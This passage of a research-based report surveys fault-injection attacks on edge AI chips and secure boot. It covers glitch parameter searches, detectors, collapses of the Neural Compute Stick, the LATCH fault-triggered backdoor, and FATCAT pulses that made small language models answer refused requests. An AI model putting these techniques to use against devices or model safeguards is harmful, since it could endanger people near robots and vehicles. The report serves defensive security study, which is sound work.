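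EMFI avoids this work and can act through a standard plastic package. For *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025), the security team at Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, opened a phone, removed its circuit board and placed a coil over the main processor. The team connected laboratory power supplies and a serial line but did not have to modify the board.

A laser is by far the most precise tool. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used one to attack the RP2350, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in 2024, switching on two bits of one register by aiming at two points about 1.7 micrometres apart. The equipment cost about $250,000. Reaching the silicon means removing part of the package and sometimes thinning the chip, which can break its connecting wires. Too strong a pulse can also cause latch-up, a kind of short circuit inside the chip that may leave it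 unresponsive.

Lasers are becoming cheaper, though. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* gives the results of the company's contest, which offered $20,000 for extracting a secret from the RP2350. One winner, Kévin Courdesses, built his own laser system on a limited budget, and Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of what such attacks cost. Opening the chip without breaking it may now be a bigger obstacle than the price of the laser, especially for a thief with only one device.

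Liu and colleagues list success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic fault injection and nearly 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a different experiment on a different target, so the comparison between methods is only rough.

### Finding the place and the moment

Once the equipment works, the attacker has to find settings that produce a useful fault. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) treats voltage glitching as a search over three settings: the delay after a starting signal, the voltage during the glitch, and the glitch's length. The delay determines which operation the glitch hits, and the other two determine how severe it is. A glitch that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong crashes the device, so useful faults occur only in a narrow range between the two, and only at certain delays.

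Testing every combination is slow, since fifty voltages, fifty lengths and a thousand delays make 2.5 million trials, and a coil adds its position and height as further settings. Programs that learn from each trial are faster. Hossain and colleagues' software sorts the device's responses into five classes, including normal operation, a crash, and an error other than the one the attacker wants. Even before the first success, a crash is useful because it shows that the glitch was too severe. On two of the three test programs, an encryption routine and a loop, the software's two search methods needed between 2 and 85 times fewer trials than established methods. On the third, a password check, both new methods succeeded, while the established ones never did in 5,000 trials. The tests used three units of one test board, and the savings on a phone processor could be quite different.

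Koffas and Vadnala tested 64 points across a package six millimetres wide to find the best coil position. At the two lower clock speeds, faults occurred only when the coil was near the pins that connect the chip to its external flash memory and the program was too long for the on-chip cache. The pulses most likely corrupted instructions on their way into the chip. At the highest speed, faults also occurred in programs that ran entirely from the cache, most often in the one that repeatedly loaded and stored data.

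Santhosh and colleagues recommend searching a coarse grid first, then a finer one around promising spots, because moving the coil by a millimetre can change both the likelihood and the type of fault. Repeated pulses at the same spot also produced different numbers of errors, so an attacker learns little from one trial per point. *Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014) also found that very few positions over a 32-bit microcontroller produced a fault.

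A laser search takes much longer without some idea of where to aim, so Plin first narrowed the area using the faint infrared light that transistors emit when they switch. A camera photographed the chip while a program repeatedly flipped chosen bits of the target register, then again while it flipped others. Subtracting one set of images from the other removed most of the light from unrelated circuits. Each comparison took about 11 hours of exposure. The laser then scanned only 0.006% of the chip's logic area before it found both points.

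Timing matters less when the target is a stored value that doesn't change. Plin's register kept its value while the processor waited, so the laser could hit it at any time. The same is true of a weight held in on-chip memory.

### Spare units, triggers and repeated trials

Much of the search requires a device that runs the attacker's own test program. Plin's program set the register to a known value before each pulse and reported its contents afterwards. A locked product won't run such a program, so an attacker would do this part of the search on an unlocked spare and apply the results to the target.

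Plin mapped the chip before locking it, and then needed as little as five seconds to regain debugging access. A thief would instead have to transfer the positions from another unit. This may well be possible because chips of the same version share one layout, but an error of a micrometre or two would be enough to miss.

The attacker also needs a trigger, the signal from which the delay is measured. In most laboratory tests, the program changes the voltage on a pin just before the operation of interest. A finished product normally gives no such signal, so the attacker has to find a substitute. Ledger's team used messages on the phone processor's serial line. In a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, Zhang and Lu (2026) described finding the right moment from the chip's electromagnetic emissions together with signals on its memory bus.

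With a poor trigger, the time between the signal and the target operation varies from run to run, which is called jitter, and the glitch often hits something else. *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) reports that settings that had once caused a particular fault reproduced it in only a small share of later trials, mostly because of jitter.

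A low success rate is acceptable if trials are fast. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* trials on average, and the chance of at least one success in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1%, a thousand trials give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. A script runs each trial by starting the operation, firing the glitch, reading the response, and resetting the device if it has stopped answering. Liu and colleagues therefore measure an attack by its average time to success. An attack that works 0.1% of the time but allows 1,000 trials a minute takes one minute on average, while one that works 1% of the time at ten trials a minute takes ten minutes.

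Ledger's attack succeeded in 0.1% to 1% of trials. The phone processor restarted about once a second, so a success took between two and 17 minutes on average. If a poor trigger had delivered only one pulse in a hundred at the right moment, the 17 minutes would have become 28 hours.

### Why modern edge chips are harder targets

A high clock rate makes it easier to cause an error but harder to choose which one. Each step has less spare time, so timing errors are easier to cause. Koffas and Vadnala ran the same processor at three speeds, and both glitches and electromagnetic pulses succeeded most often at the highest. But a fast chip also does more while the disturbance lasts, which makes the resulting error harder to control. One of their pulses covered less than a single clock cycle at the lowest speed and 16 cycles at the highest. A fast chip therefore suits an attacker who only wants to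 reduce a model's accuracy.

Power and clock circuits inside the chip remove some of the attacker's access. The RP2350 has a built-in voltage regulator, and engineers at the security company IOActive had to cut a track on the circuit board to bypass it for *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. They could do this because the regulator's output passes through the board before it reaches the processor core. If a regulator feeds the core entirely inside the package, there is no track to cut. An internal clock likewise prevents a direct clock glitch, although Koffas and Vadnala point out that some chips start up on a slower external clock and switch to the internal one later.

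Many phone processors have their main memory in a second package stacked on top, between the coil and the processor. The added distance weakens the pulse. Removing the memory would let an attacker get the coil closer, but the device needs that memory to run.

Parallel computation also makes these attacks harder. An AI accelerator may carry out thousands of multiplications at once, so a very local fault corrupts only a tiny part of the work, while a wide one corrupts many values that the attacker did not choose. The timing is less regular too. *Lightning* (2021), which causes its glitches from software, reports that the moment when a particular GPU unit performs a particular computation is slightly unpredictable, and uses a search algorithm to refine the attack's settings.

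Even so, modern chips are not immune. Ledger's team gained full control of a MediaTek processor built on a 4-nanometre process about three months after starting work. They attacked its start-up program, which runs the same short sequence every time, so their result is weak evidence of how easily someone could hit a chosen computation in such a chip's neural processing unit. MediaTek responded that EMFI attacks are out of scope for this chip, which it designed for consumer products, and that products with higher security needs should have their own countermeasures.

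### Detectors, shields and random delays

A chip can monitor its own voltage and timing. The RP2350 has four glitch detectors, each with two storage cells that normally hold the same value. A glitch that changes only one cell creates a mismatch. One cell also has a delay in its feedback path, so if a glitch changes both, their values should differ at the next clock tick. Either kind of mismatch resets the chip.

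With the detectors off, up to 14% of IOActive's voltage glitches disturbed a test loop. The second of the four sensitivity settings made no difference, and the third reduced the best rate to about 7%. At the highest setting, only about one glitch in 625,000 succeeded without detection. IOActive could make 30 attempts a second, so an undetected success still took less than six hours on average.

Those were ideal conditions, with a clean trigger, a fast reset, and a program that ran the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles. If each restart took ten seconds, an attack with the same success rate would take 72 days. If the trigger were also right only one time in ten, it would take almost two years. IOActive estimates that a real attack with this type of glitch may take several months, particularly if the software adds checks and random delays. The detectors can make an attack too slow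 to be practical, though they don't prevent it.

Attackers found faster ways around the detectors. In *Security through Transparency* (2025), Muench, Cullen and colleagues explain that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the program that starts the chip over USB uses a slower clock, which helped Muench glitch it undetected. Cullen attacked a supply line that the detectors did not monitor. EMFI also got past the detectors because they measure only at fixed places on the chip, and a pulse can act elsewhere. Plin's laser attack succeeded on a later version of the chip with the detectors at their highest setting.

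Placing more sensors across a chip would leave fewer gaps in coverage. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) presents a prototype that detects timing faults. Voltage, electromagnetic interference and temperature all affect how fast the logic works, so one type of sensor can detect several methods of attack. The prototype is meant to complement laser sensors, since a laser can flip a bit without causing a timing error.

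*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, by Maji, Lee and colleagues, describes a neural-network chip with built-in fault detection. The chip reads its weights from external memory in encrypted blocks of 64. Before encryption, the designers set the last bit of each 8-bit weight so that the weight contains an even number of ones, which hardly affects accuracy. The chip checks for this after decryption. If a fault changes even one bit of an encrypted block, decryption can scramble all 64 weights, and each then has a 50% chance of passing the check. The chance that all of them pass is (1/2)⁶⁴, about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

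The encryption circuit also serves as a pulse detector. It runs alongside the network's arithmetic and checks itself for errors, and a pulse wide enough to disturb the arithmetic will probably disturb the circuit too. Maji and colleagues first switched the protections off and searched the whole chip for its most vulnerable spot. With the protections on, the chip detected all 100,000 faults in each of three tests, which targeted the weights, the inputs and the computations. The additions increased the chip's area by 5.9% and the energy for each multiplication by 37%. *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, a later version of the work, also covers clock glitches.

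Detecting every fault in 100,000 attempts is good evidence that the pulse detector would stop a casual attacker. It puts the rate of missed faults below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. But a test of this size would probably not reveal a rate as low as the RP2350's one in 625,000, which an attacker with a fast, automated bench can exploit. The detector also depends on the disturbance being wide, and a laser aimed at a single multiplier might not affect the encryption circuit.

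A metal cover weakens the pulse from an EMFI coil, but an attacker who has the device can usually remove it. Breier and Hou describe chips with a fine wire mesh in the package that stops conducting when cut, and light sensors that react when the silicon is exposed. These make laser attacks harder but don't help against EMFI, which leaves the package intact.

Random delays make a glitch harder to time. If a chip waits before a sensitive operation, and the wait has 100 equally likely lengths, a glitch at a fixed moment succeeds only a hundredth as often. The RP2350 uses such delays, but Hextree, a security team that Raspberry Pi hired to evaluate the chip, found that side-channel measurements could reveal them. An attacker who can see when the delay ends can time the glitch from that point.

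A chip can also do the same work twice and compare the results, which forces the attacker to cause two matching faults. Hextree disturbed two chosen instructions in one run fairly reliably, and Breier and Hou cite an attack in which two lasers put the same fault into both copies of a circuit. For a neural network, duplication also roughly doubles the computation, which is a serious drawback on a battery-powered device.

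## What have fault attacks on edge AI hardware achieved?

In experiments on real chips, researchers have used faults to ruin a classifier's accuracy, push its answers towards a chosen group of classes, and trigger a backdoor hidden in its weights. Most experiments used small chips and simple image classifiers. Many researchers also had help that a thief would lack, such as a signal from the device at the start of each computation.

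### Pulses on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2

Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 is an AI accelerator that plugs into a computer's USB port. The computer sends it a trained network once, then sends images and gets back a score for each class. Intel has not published the layout of the stick's main chip, and its standard software cannot read the loaded weights back.

In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues reported the first fault experiments on this device. They removed its plastic case and fired bursts of electromagnetic pulses at the chip while it ran a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The delay between the computer's starting signal and any given layer varied from run to run, so they spread the pulses over the whole computation instead of aiming at one layer. After about 10 million attempts, they retested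 settings that had produced wrong answers. In that test, 21% of attempts made the network misread the digit, 32% caused a system error, and 47% caused no successful fault.

The pulses caused wrong answers in two ways. Sometimes a few values in one of the last layers jumped from around −2 to more than 2,000, and the network gave one wrong digit a score of 1 and every other digit 0. At other times many values in an earlier layer shifted by about 1 on average, and the final scores were spread over several digits, with a wrong digit scoring highest. Some pulses also changed about 300 values in the first layer very slightly, but these errors did not carry through the later layers to the answer.

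In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) used single pulses and much larger networks. The three networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, sort photographs into 1,000 classes and normally classify 71% to 78% of the test images correctly. The team found two sensitive spots on the chip in about 16,000 exploratory trials, again with the casing off. They then ran 1,536 trials with fixed settings at one of these spots, 256 for each combination of network and timing. Each trial used one pulse and 512 images, and the team reloaded the model between trials.

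| Network | Time of the pulse | No real change | Slightly less accurate | Collapsed until reload | Stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While classifying | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | While classifying | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | While classifying | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Idle, model loaded | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Idle, model loaded | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
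| VGG-11 | Idle, model loaded | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

After a collapse, accuracy stayed below 5% on later images, and the stick reported no error. Reloading the model always restored accuracy, so the pulse had not permanently damaged the chip. At these rates, an attacker targeting the right spot would need three to five pulses on average to cause a collapse.

The results on idle devices matter most for a threat model, because they show that an attacker doesn't have to time the fault to coincide with an inference. Someone could disturb a device that has already loaded its weights and is waiting for input, and it would then misclassify whatever came next. Checking the weights as they are loaded would not detect this.

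Finding the right spot is still a serious obstacle. When the team fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before classification began, only three clearly caused a collapse. Pulses between the two sensitive spots mostly made the stick hang. The map also came from a single stick. A thief who practised on a bought unit would need the same positions to work on another stick, and nobody has shown that they do.

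The attacker also had little control over the wrong answers. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full output after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, scores reached the largest number the stick can represent, and every image got the same class. That class varied from one collapse to the next, even though the pulse settings stayed the same. In the other ten, the scores were of normal size, but the network predicted only about 350 different classes, down from about 640, and its predictions matched those of the undamaged network on roughly 23% of images.

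The pulses in these trials were timed only to within some milliseconds, so the team could not tell which layer a pulse had hit, or whether it had damaged weights, instructions or configuration data. The team also ran no matching series without pulses, so a USB fault or overheating could have caused some of the failures. These are unlikely to explain many of them, because the collapses clustered at particular spots, and another setting produced ten collapses in 64 trials on each of two days.

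### Checks that the host computer can run

Kučerák and colleagues recommend checks that need no change to the stick. The simplest is a watchdog, a timer on the host computer that restarts the device when it stops responding. In the experiments, cutting the power and reloading the model fixed every hang.

The host can detect a collapse by regularly running a few reference images through the stick and comparing the results with stored ones. A watchdog would not detect it, because the stick keeps returning results. If every image gets the same class, two reference images from different classes are enough to reveal the collapse. In the milder kind of collapse, an image still gets its usual class about 23% of the time. If the images fail independently, the probability that five reference images all get their usual classes is about 0.23⁵, or one in 1,500.

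The less often the host runs this check, the more harm a collapse can do. A camera that classifies 20 images a second and runs the check once a minute could misclassify up to 1,200 images before detecting the collapse.

Small losses of accuracy are harder to catch, since the network may well still get the reference images right. Kučerák and colleagues suggest running each image on two separate accelerators to detect disagreement, or on three to take a majority vote. Running it twice on the same stick would not help, because both runs would use the same damaged model. The host can't read the weights back to compare them with the originals, but it could reload the model on a schedule, which removes the damage without having to detect it.

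### Number formats under a real pulse

Breier and colleagues tested how much the limited range of 8-bit weights protects a network, compared with floating point, when a pulse flips many bits at once. They put a network's weights into a separate 4-megabyte memory chip with no error correction, fired one pulse at the chip, read the weights back, and ran the damaged network on a desktop GPU. Most of the models were too big for the chip, so the team damaged them one 4-megabyte piece at a time. They tested 352 damaged versions in all.

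This design isolates the effect of wrong weights. It does not test whether a pulse could corrupt the weights inside an integrated accelerator, where memory and processor share a chip and error correction may repair the faults. An attacker in the equivalent real-world scenario would disturb an external memory chip before or while the device starts.

Each pulse corrupted an average of 6% to 7.5% of the bits, or about two million, with only small differences between formats. In the 32-bit floating-point models, more than 1% of the weights in the damaged piece became "not a number", a value that makes any sum that includes it "not a number" too, and other weights grew to around 10³⁸. The accuracy of all these models fell to about the level of guessing, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. The 16-bit models also fell to about that level, except that VGG-11 kept an accuracy of about 63% when the pulse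 hit only its last piece.

The 8-bit models did better, but only in some places:

| 8-bit model | Undamaged | First piece hit | Middle piece hit | Last piece hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

Breier and colleagues report in their summary that 8-bit VGG-11 keeps an accuracy of around 70%, but that figure applies when a pulse hits one of the model's middle pieces. One very large layer takes up about 98 megabytes, roughly three quarters of the model, and a single pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. The first layers are small enough to fit entirely in one 4-megabyte piece, and every later layer depends on their output.

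A random pulse would therefore probably leave 8-bit VGG-11 unharmed, but an attacker who knows where the first layers are stored could damage it as badly as a floating-point model. Limiting the size of each number doesn't help much when thousands of numbers are wrong or when the fault damages the program. The Neural Compute Stick still collapsed, and in about half of the recorded collapses its scores reached the limit of their number format.

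Damage on this scale is easy to detect. Breier and colleagues describe RADAR, a defence that stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights and verifies it while the model runs. On ResNet-18 it detected 96.1% of attacks and added about 1% to the computation. If each corrupted group has a one-in-four chance of passing a two-bit check, ten corrupted groups all pass about once in a million cases, and pulses like these would corrupt far more than ten. An attack that flips a single well-chosen bit corrupts only one group, so the check has far fewer chances to catch it. Another scheme, HASHTAG, uses cryptographic hashes instead of simple checksums.

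### Steering the answer with a clock glitch

Making a classifier give wrong answers is easier than choosing which answers it gives. In *Derailed* (2024), Ordoñez and Yang came close to choosing the answers on an AMD FPGA board configured with a ready-made neural-network accelerator. They ran three 8-bit classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes.

The attack exploits the order in which this accelerator computes its final scores. The accelerator processes up to 16 classes at a time, from the first class in the list to the last, so a clock glitch corrupts only the scores being computed at that moment. Some of those scores fall, which rarely changes the answer because most classes would not have had the highest score anyway. Others rise sharply, and one of those classes becomes the answer.

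The attacker doesn't need to know the network. Ordoñez and Yang glitched the clock at different moments throughout a run and measured the accuracy. It dropped furthest, to between 10% and 20%, when they glitched the final layer. They then tested 30,000 images to match moments within that layer to classes. In the best case, 93% of images on ResNet-50 got an answer in the intended range, compared with 92% on MobileNetV2 and 81% on InceptionV1.

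That range is a group of neighbouring classes, so the attacker cannot choose the exact class. This may still be enough for some purposes, because the standard list of 1,000 classes often puts similar things, such as dog breeds, next to each other. An attacker who wants a person's face or a vehicle to be classified as a dog would not need a particular breed.

Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, attacked an even later step, the comparison that finds the highest class score, on an FPGA that recognised handwritten digits. A single glitch during that comparison made the chip skip one class chosen by the attacker, so that a 4, for example, came out as some other digit. The attacker could not choose which digit replaced it. The attack worked 80% to 87% of the time without causing errors on the other digits.

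Reported accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. If the attack affects only one of the ten digits, the two lower figures can't describe all the images. They equal 94.7 minus the two success rates, so they probably refer only to images of the attacked digit.

Both attacks assume a lot of access. Ordoñez and Yang's attacker knows nothing about the network's structure or weights, but controls the clock. Their glitch circuit sat inside the same FPGA as the accelerator, which sent it a signal whenever a run began. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues object in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) that clock-glitch attacks on FPGAs generally assume the attacker has the hardware design and can modify the internal clock. Someone who can add a circuit to a camera's FPGA could usually replace the network as well, which would be simpler and more reliable.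 The results are better read as showing what a precisely timed fault can do, and a thief would have to achieve the same precision from outside the chip.

The obvious defence is to compute the last layer twice and compare the scores. Ordoñez and Yang consider the overhead of standard duplication high and would prefer to recompute only selected results. But in their timings, the final layer takes only about 0.4% to 1.2% of a run, so repeating it alone would add little time. They also propose circuits that detect timing errors, and separate clocks for different parts of the chip.

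### Microcontrollers and skipped instructions

A microcontroller runs a neural network as an ordinary program, one instruction after another, and skipping a single instruction can remove a large part of the computation. *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on a Cortex-M4, an Arm processor core common in microcontrollers. The network tested had 70,914 parameters and sorted pictures of clothes into ten categories.

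Its first layer applies 32 filters to the image in a loop. A pulse made the processor skip the instruction that jumps back to the start of the loop, so the program continued without the remaining filters. Leaving the loop after the first filter reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but leaving it after the 17th made little difference, probably because the early filters had already picked out most of the useful features. The measured results closely matched the simulation, apart from a few missed pulses and crashes.

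The sensitive area measured 0.2 by 0.1 millimetres on a chip measuring 4 by 4 millimetres, or about 1/800 of its surface. The device also sent a signal that triggered the equipment.

A program can detect this fault by counting how often the loop has run. Hommes and colleagues describe the same check for softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, along with a check that the probabilities add up to 1. An earlier clock glitch had ended the softmax loop too soon, so that the model put every image in the first class. Both checks take little computation, but neither detects an error made before softmax, because wrong scores also produce probabilities that add up to 1.

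Devices that keep learning after their release can store a fault in what they learn. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, glitched the voltage and clock of a microcontroller that was learning by trial and error. In the simplest version of this method, the device keeps a table with a value *Q* for every action in every situation, which estimates the total reward that the action will bring. After each action it calculates

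new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

where *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* the importance of later rewards, both between 0 and 1. If a fault makes one *Q* infinite, multiplying it by 1 − *α* leaves it infinite, and no later experience can bring it back down. The value can also spread, because every situation that leads to this one now has an infinite "best *Q*" in its sum.

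In a simulation of a traffic light that learns from the traffic, one infinite value corrupted less than 4% of the table but increased the vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold. However, the team found no voltage glitch that reliably forced the light to take a particular one of its two actions.

Slooff and colleagues also tested a version that keeps three copies of the table and takes a majority vote. This corrected all the faults they injected into the traffic controller, though a glitch could still halt the device. The copies share the same reward signal and voting code, and the vote does not protect against a fault in either. Rejecting any table entry that is not a finite number within a plausible range would stop the infinite values using fewer resources, but it would not catch a wrong value within that range.

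### A backdoor that a fault triggers

In an attack called LATCH, Hommes and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger is a hardware fault instead of something in the input. The model behaves normally for every possible image until someone disturbs the chip in a particular way, then gives the answer the attacker chose.

The attack has three steps. First, the attacker buys a board with the same microcontroller as the target and looks for a fault that repeatedly changes one byte to the same unusual value during a computation. The byte may be in the copied image or in the output of a network layer.

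Next the attacker plants the backdoor. During training, the attacker can set that byte to the unusual value in some of the examples and label them with the chosen class, so that the network learns to associate the two. An attacker who only gets hold of the finished model can edit its weights by hand to create a path from the byte to the chosen class. Once the model is in the product, the attacker approaches the device and causes the fault while the device is classifying an image.

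An attacker using LATCH therefore needs access to both the model before its release and the device afterwards. A fault in a single byte made no difference to a normal model's accuracy, and the backdoor stays inactive unless the byte takes the special value. Many threat models assume that the company's release process can be trusted, which excludes this attack.

Hommes and colleagues tried it on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers running small networks that classified handwritten digits or small colour photographs. When the fault produced the intended value, the networks assigned every test image to the chosen class. A pulse produced that value in 34% of attempts on the copied image, 13% to 20% on the layers of the digit networks, and 6% on the photograph network. The 13% attack targeted a multiply-and-add instruction in a widely used software library, and half of the images needed no more than six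 attempts. Voltage glitches on the layers worked almost every time, but on a test board that ran at less than a quarter of the speed.

The team also ran four established backdoor detectors on the altered models. This is how many of them raised an alarm:

| Location of the changed byte | Digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Copied image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Output of the first layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
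| Output of the second layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of these detectors search for a pattern in the input that forces one answer. They can find one if the changed byte is a pixel, but if the byte is deeper in the network, there may be no image that produces the same effect. The team adapted one detector, STRIP, which mixes each incoming image with others and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. When the adapted version caused the fault itself during the test, it found the backdoor almost perfectly but also rejected nearly every harmless image.

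The hidden trigger is harder to use than an ordinary one. Hommes and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit. With an ordinary backdoor, an attacker could put a sticker on the sign and leave. With LATCH, they would need a coil next to the car's processor when the sign comes into view, and would have to hide the equipment in the car beforehand. They would also get only one attempt per image, though the camera might capture the sign in several frames. The researchers made their experiments easier by adding signals to the program to mark the targeted operation. They argue that an attacker could find the right moment from the chip's emissions, but did not test this.

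Reference images don't help against LATCH, because the model answers correctly whenever nobody is causing a fault. Repeating the computation works better because the fault lasts for only one run. If each attempt succeeds 13% of the time, two independent attempts both succeed less than 2% of the time. Repetition would not stop the voltage glitches that almost always worked.

Hommes and colleagues protected the copying of the image in a similar way. Their program reads each byte twice, masks each copy with a different random number, then unmasks both and compares them. It then reads back what it has stored. None of the 500 pulses changed the byte undetected, and the program detected a fault after 21% of them. Two faults in quick succession could defeat the check. The team's pulse generator took too long to recharge to produce them, but the team points out that faster generators exist. Protecting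 the multiply-and-add instruction this way turns one instruction into ten, which would severely slow the whole network.

A signature check on the model requires fewer resources where it applies. It would detect changes made to the weights after the manufacturer signed them, but not earlier poisoning of the training data.

### From test boards to commercial accelerators

Few of these targets resemble a modern AI product. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical attacks on neural networks, and only one of them, the first study of the Neural Compute Stick, concerned a commercial AI accelerator. Four used FPGAs. The other 12 used microcontrollers or, in the case of Breier and colleagues, a separate memory chip. The experimental conditions also differ in how much they help the attacker:

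| Experiment | Hardware | Network | Help for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kučerák and colleagues | Neural Compute Stick 2 | Photograph classifiers | Sensitive spots mapped on the same unit |
| Breier and colleagues | Separate memory chip | Photograph classifiers | Direct access to memory without error correction |
| Ordoñez and Yang | FPGA | Photograph classifiers | Glitch circuit inside the FPGA |
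| Gaine and colleagues | Microcontroller | 70,914-parameter clothing classifier | Signal from the program |
| Slooff and colleagues | Microcontroller | Value tables and very small networks | Signal from the program |
| Hommes and colleagues | Microcontroller | Small image classifiers | Signal from the program and a backdoored model |

Microcontrollers are popular targets because they are slow, cheap and well documented, and they run one instruction at a time. Many sensors and appliances also contain them. But a result from a 32-megahertz microcontroller is weak evidence about a chip that performs thousands of multiplications at once, so although only two studies cover the Neural Compute Stick, they are more informative about AI accelerators.

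*FATCAT* (2026) extended this work to much more powerful hardware. Horvath and colleagues aimed electromagnetic pulses at NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano and AGX Thor, small computers with built-in GPUs that are common in robots. They removed the heat sink and cooled the chip with a fan, but did not otherwise alter the boards. They timed the pulses by the chip's emissions, without help from its software. The pulses made small language models give coherent answers to requests that they normally refuse. Some faults lasted until the next reload, as on the Neural Compute Stick.

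The researchers also caused faults in an Orin Nano that was controlling a robot arm. The arm made sudden, dangerous movements and twice almost pinched one of them. This is the clearest evidence so far that a fault in an edge accelerator can injure someone, although the boards were developer kits used in place of locked products. For the language models, the researchers could also study the public weights beforehand to choose a target. An attacker without access to the weights would have to find a target by trial and error on the device, which the researchers did not attempt.

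Both boards encrypt their memory by default but do not check whether the encrypted data have changed, so encryption did not stop the attack. A test for invalid numbers also missed some of the faults that made the arm move dangerously. The experiments did not include a separate filter to examine a language model's answers before the user sees them. Horvath and colleagues argue that a filter on the same chip would be open to the same attack. A filter on a second processor would force the attacker to disturb two chips, but it would require more hardware and add a delay that may be too long for a robot.

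## Can physical access be used to steal the model or take over the device?

Yes, and doing so is often easier than disturbing a neural network's arithmetic. A fault in the arithmetic usually causes wrong answers the attacker did not choose, and the effect ends when the device reloads its model, if not before. An attacker who runs their own software on the device can copy the model, replace it, or read whatever the device has recorded. An attacker who only wants the model may not need to run any software, because some devices send the model unencrypted between chips.

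Faults in the arithmetic are still useful to an attacker who could take over the device. A takeover normally requires a restart, which is hard to do unnoticed while a car is driving or a robot is working. Altered software may also leave traces, whereas a fault in working memory disappears at the next restart.

### How one glitch gets past secure boot

Secure boot is meant to ensure that a device runs only software its manufacturer has approved. It starts with the boot ROM, a small program stored permanently in the chip. The boot ROM loads the next program from flash memory and checks its digital signature, which only the holder of the manufacturer's private key can produce. If the signature is valid, that program starts and checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. An attacker can rewrite the flash but not the ROM, so every later check depends on the ROM's check.

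Forging a signature is practically impossible, but an attacker can use a glitch to bypass the signature check. If verification fails, the next instruction jumps to an error routine. If a glitch makes the processor skip that jump, it starts the unapproved program. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* quotes Christian Werling of the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) as saying that, in such an attack on Tesla's entertainment computer, the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code".

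Start-up is also a far more predictable target than a running neural network. The attacker can keep restarting the device until a glitch hits the right moment, as in Ledger's attack on a phone processor.

### NVIDIA's Tegra X2

The Tegra X2 is a 2016 processor with a built-in GPU. Tesla used it in an earlier Autopilot computer, and Mercedes-Benz in its entertainment system. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used cheap, widely available equipment to attack the chip on a Jetson TX2, a module that NVIDIA sells to developers (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021).

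In the readable part of the boot ROM, they found a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing, which let them get in without attacking the signature check. The loader accepts a program over a serial line, checks it for transmission errors but not for a signature, and runs it with the highest privileges. In chips that customers buy, fuses (tiny switches that the manufacturer sets permanently) keep the boot ROM from starting the loader. A single glitch at the decision after the fuse check turned the loader on.

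The first two successes came about eight hours into an automated search. Once the team knew the right moment, the attack always worked within ten seconds and usually within two. They extracted the rest of the boot ROM and the keys to the next boot stage, then used the keys to decrypt that stage. Bittner and colleagues say that an attacker could also decrypt the later software that device makers add. Someone who controls a device from the start of boot could load their own operating system and look for a neural network from there, though the team did not copy one.

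The boot ROM stays unchanged, so the takeover ends at the next restart. To make it last, an attacker could hide a small circuit in the device that repeats the glitch at every start. One group had already sold such an implant for the Nintendo Switch, a games console with the previous Tegra chip. In a self-driving car, an implant could endanger people who have never met the attacker, because the altered software could change how the car reacts to obstacles.

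NVIDIA repeated the experiments and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were affected. NVIDIA had no simple software fix, because an update cannot rewrite a boot ROM and the X2 can apply only small patches stored in its fuses. It proposed that device makers cover the supply lines with tough epoxy or metal and build capacitors into the circuit board. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker targeting a single device could move the chip to their own board.

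NVIDIA says all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. Bittner and colleagues did not test them, but they saw several countermeasures in leaked boot code for a revised version of the older X1. Boot code can, for example, check a decision twice, or represent "yes" and "no" by numbers that differ in many bits, so that one flipped bit can't turn one into the other. The X2 had neither protection.

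### Tesla's Autopilot computer

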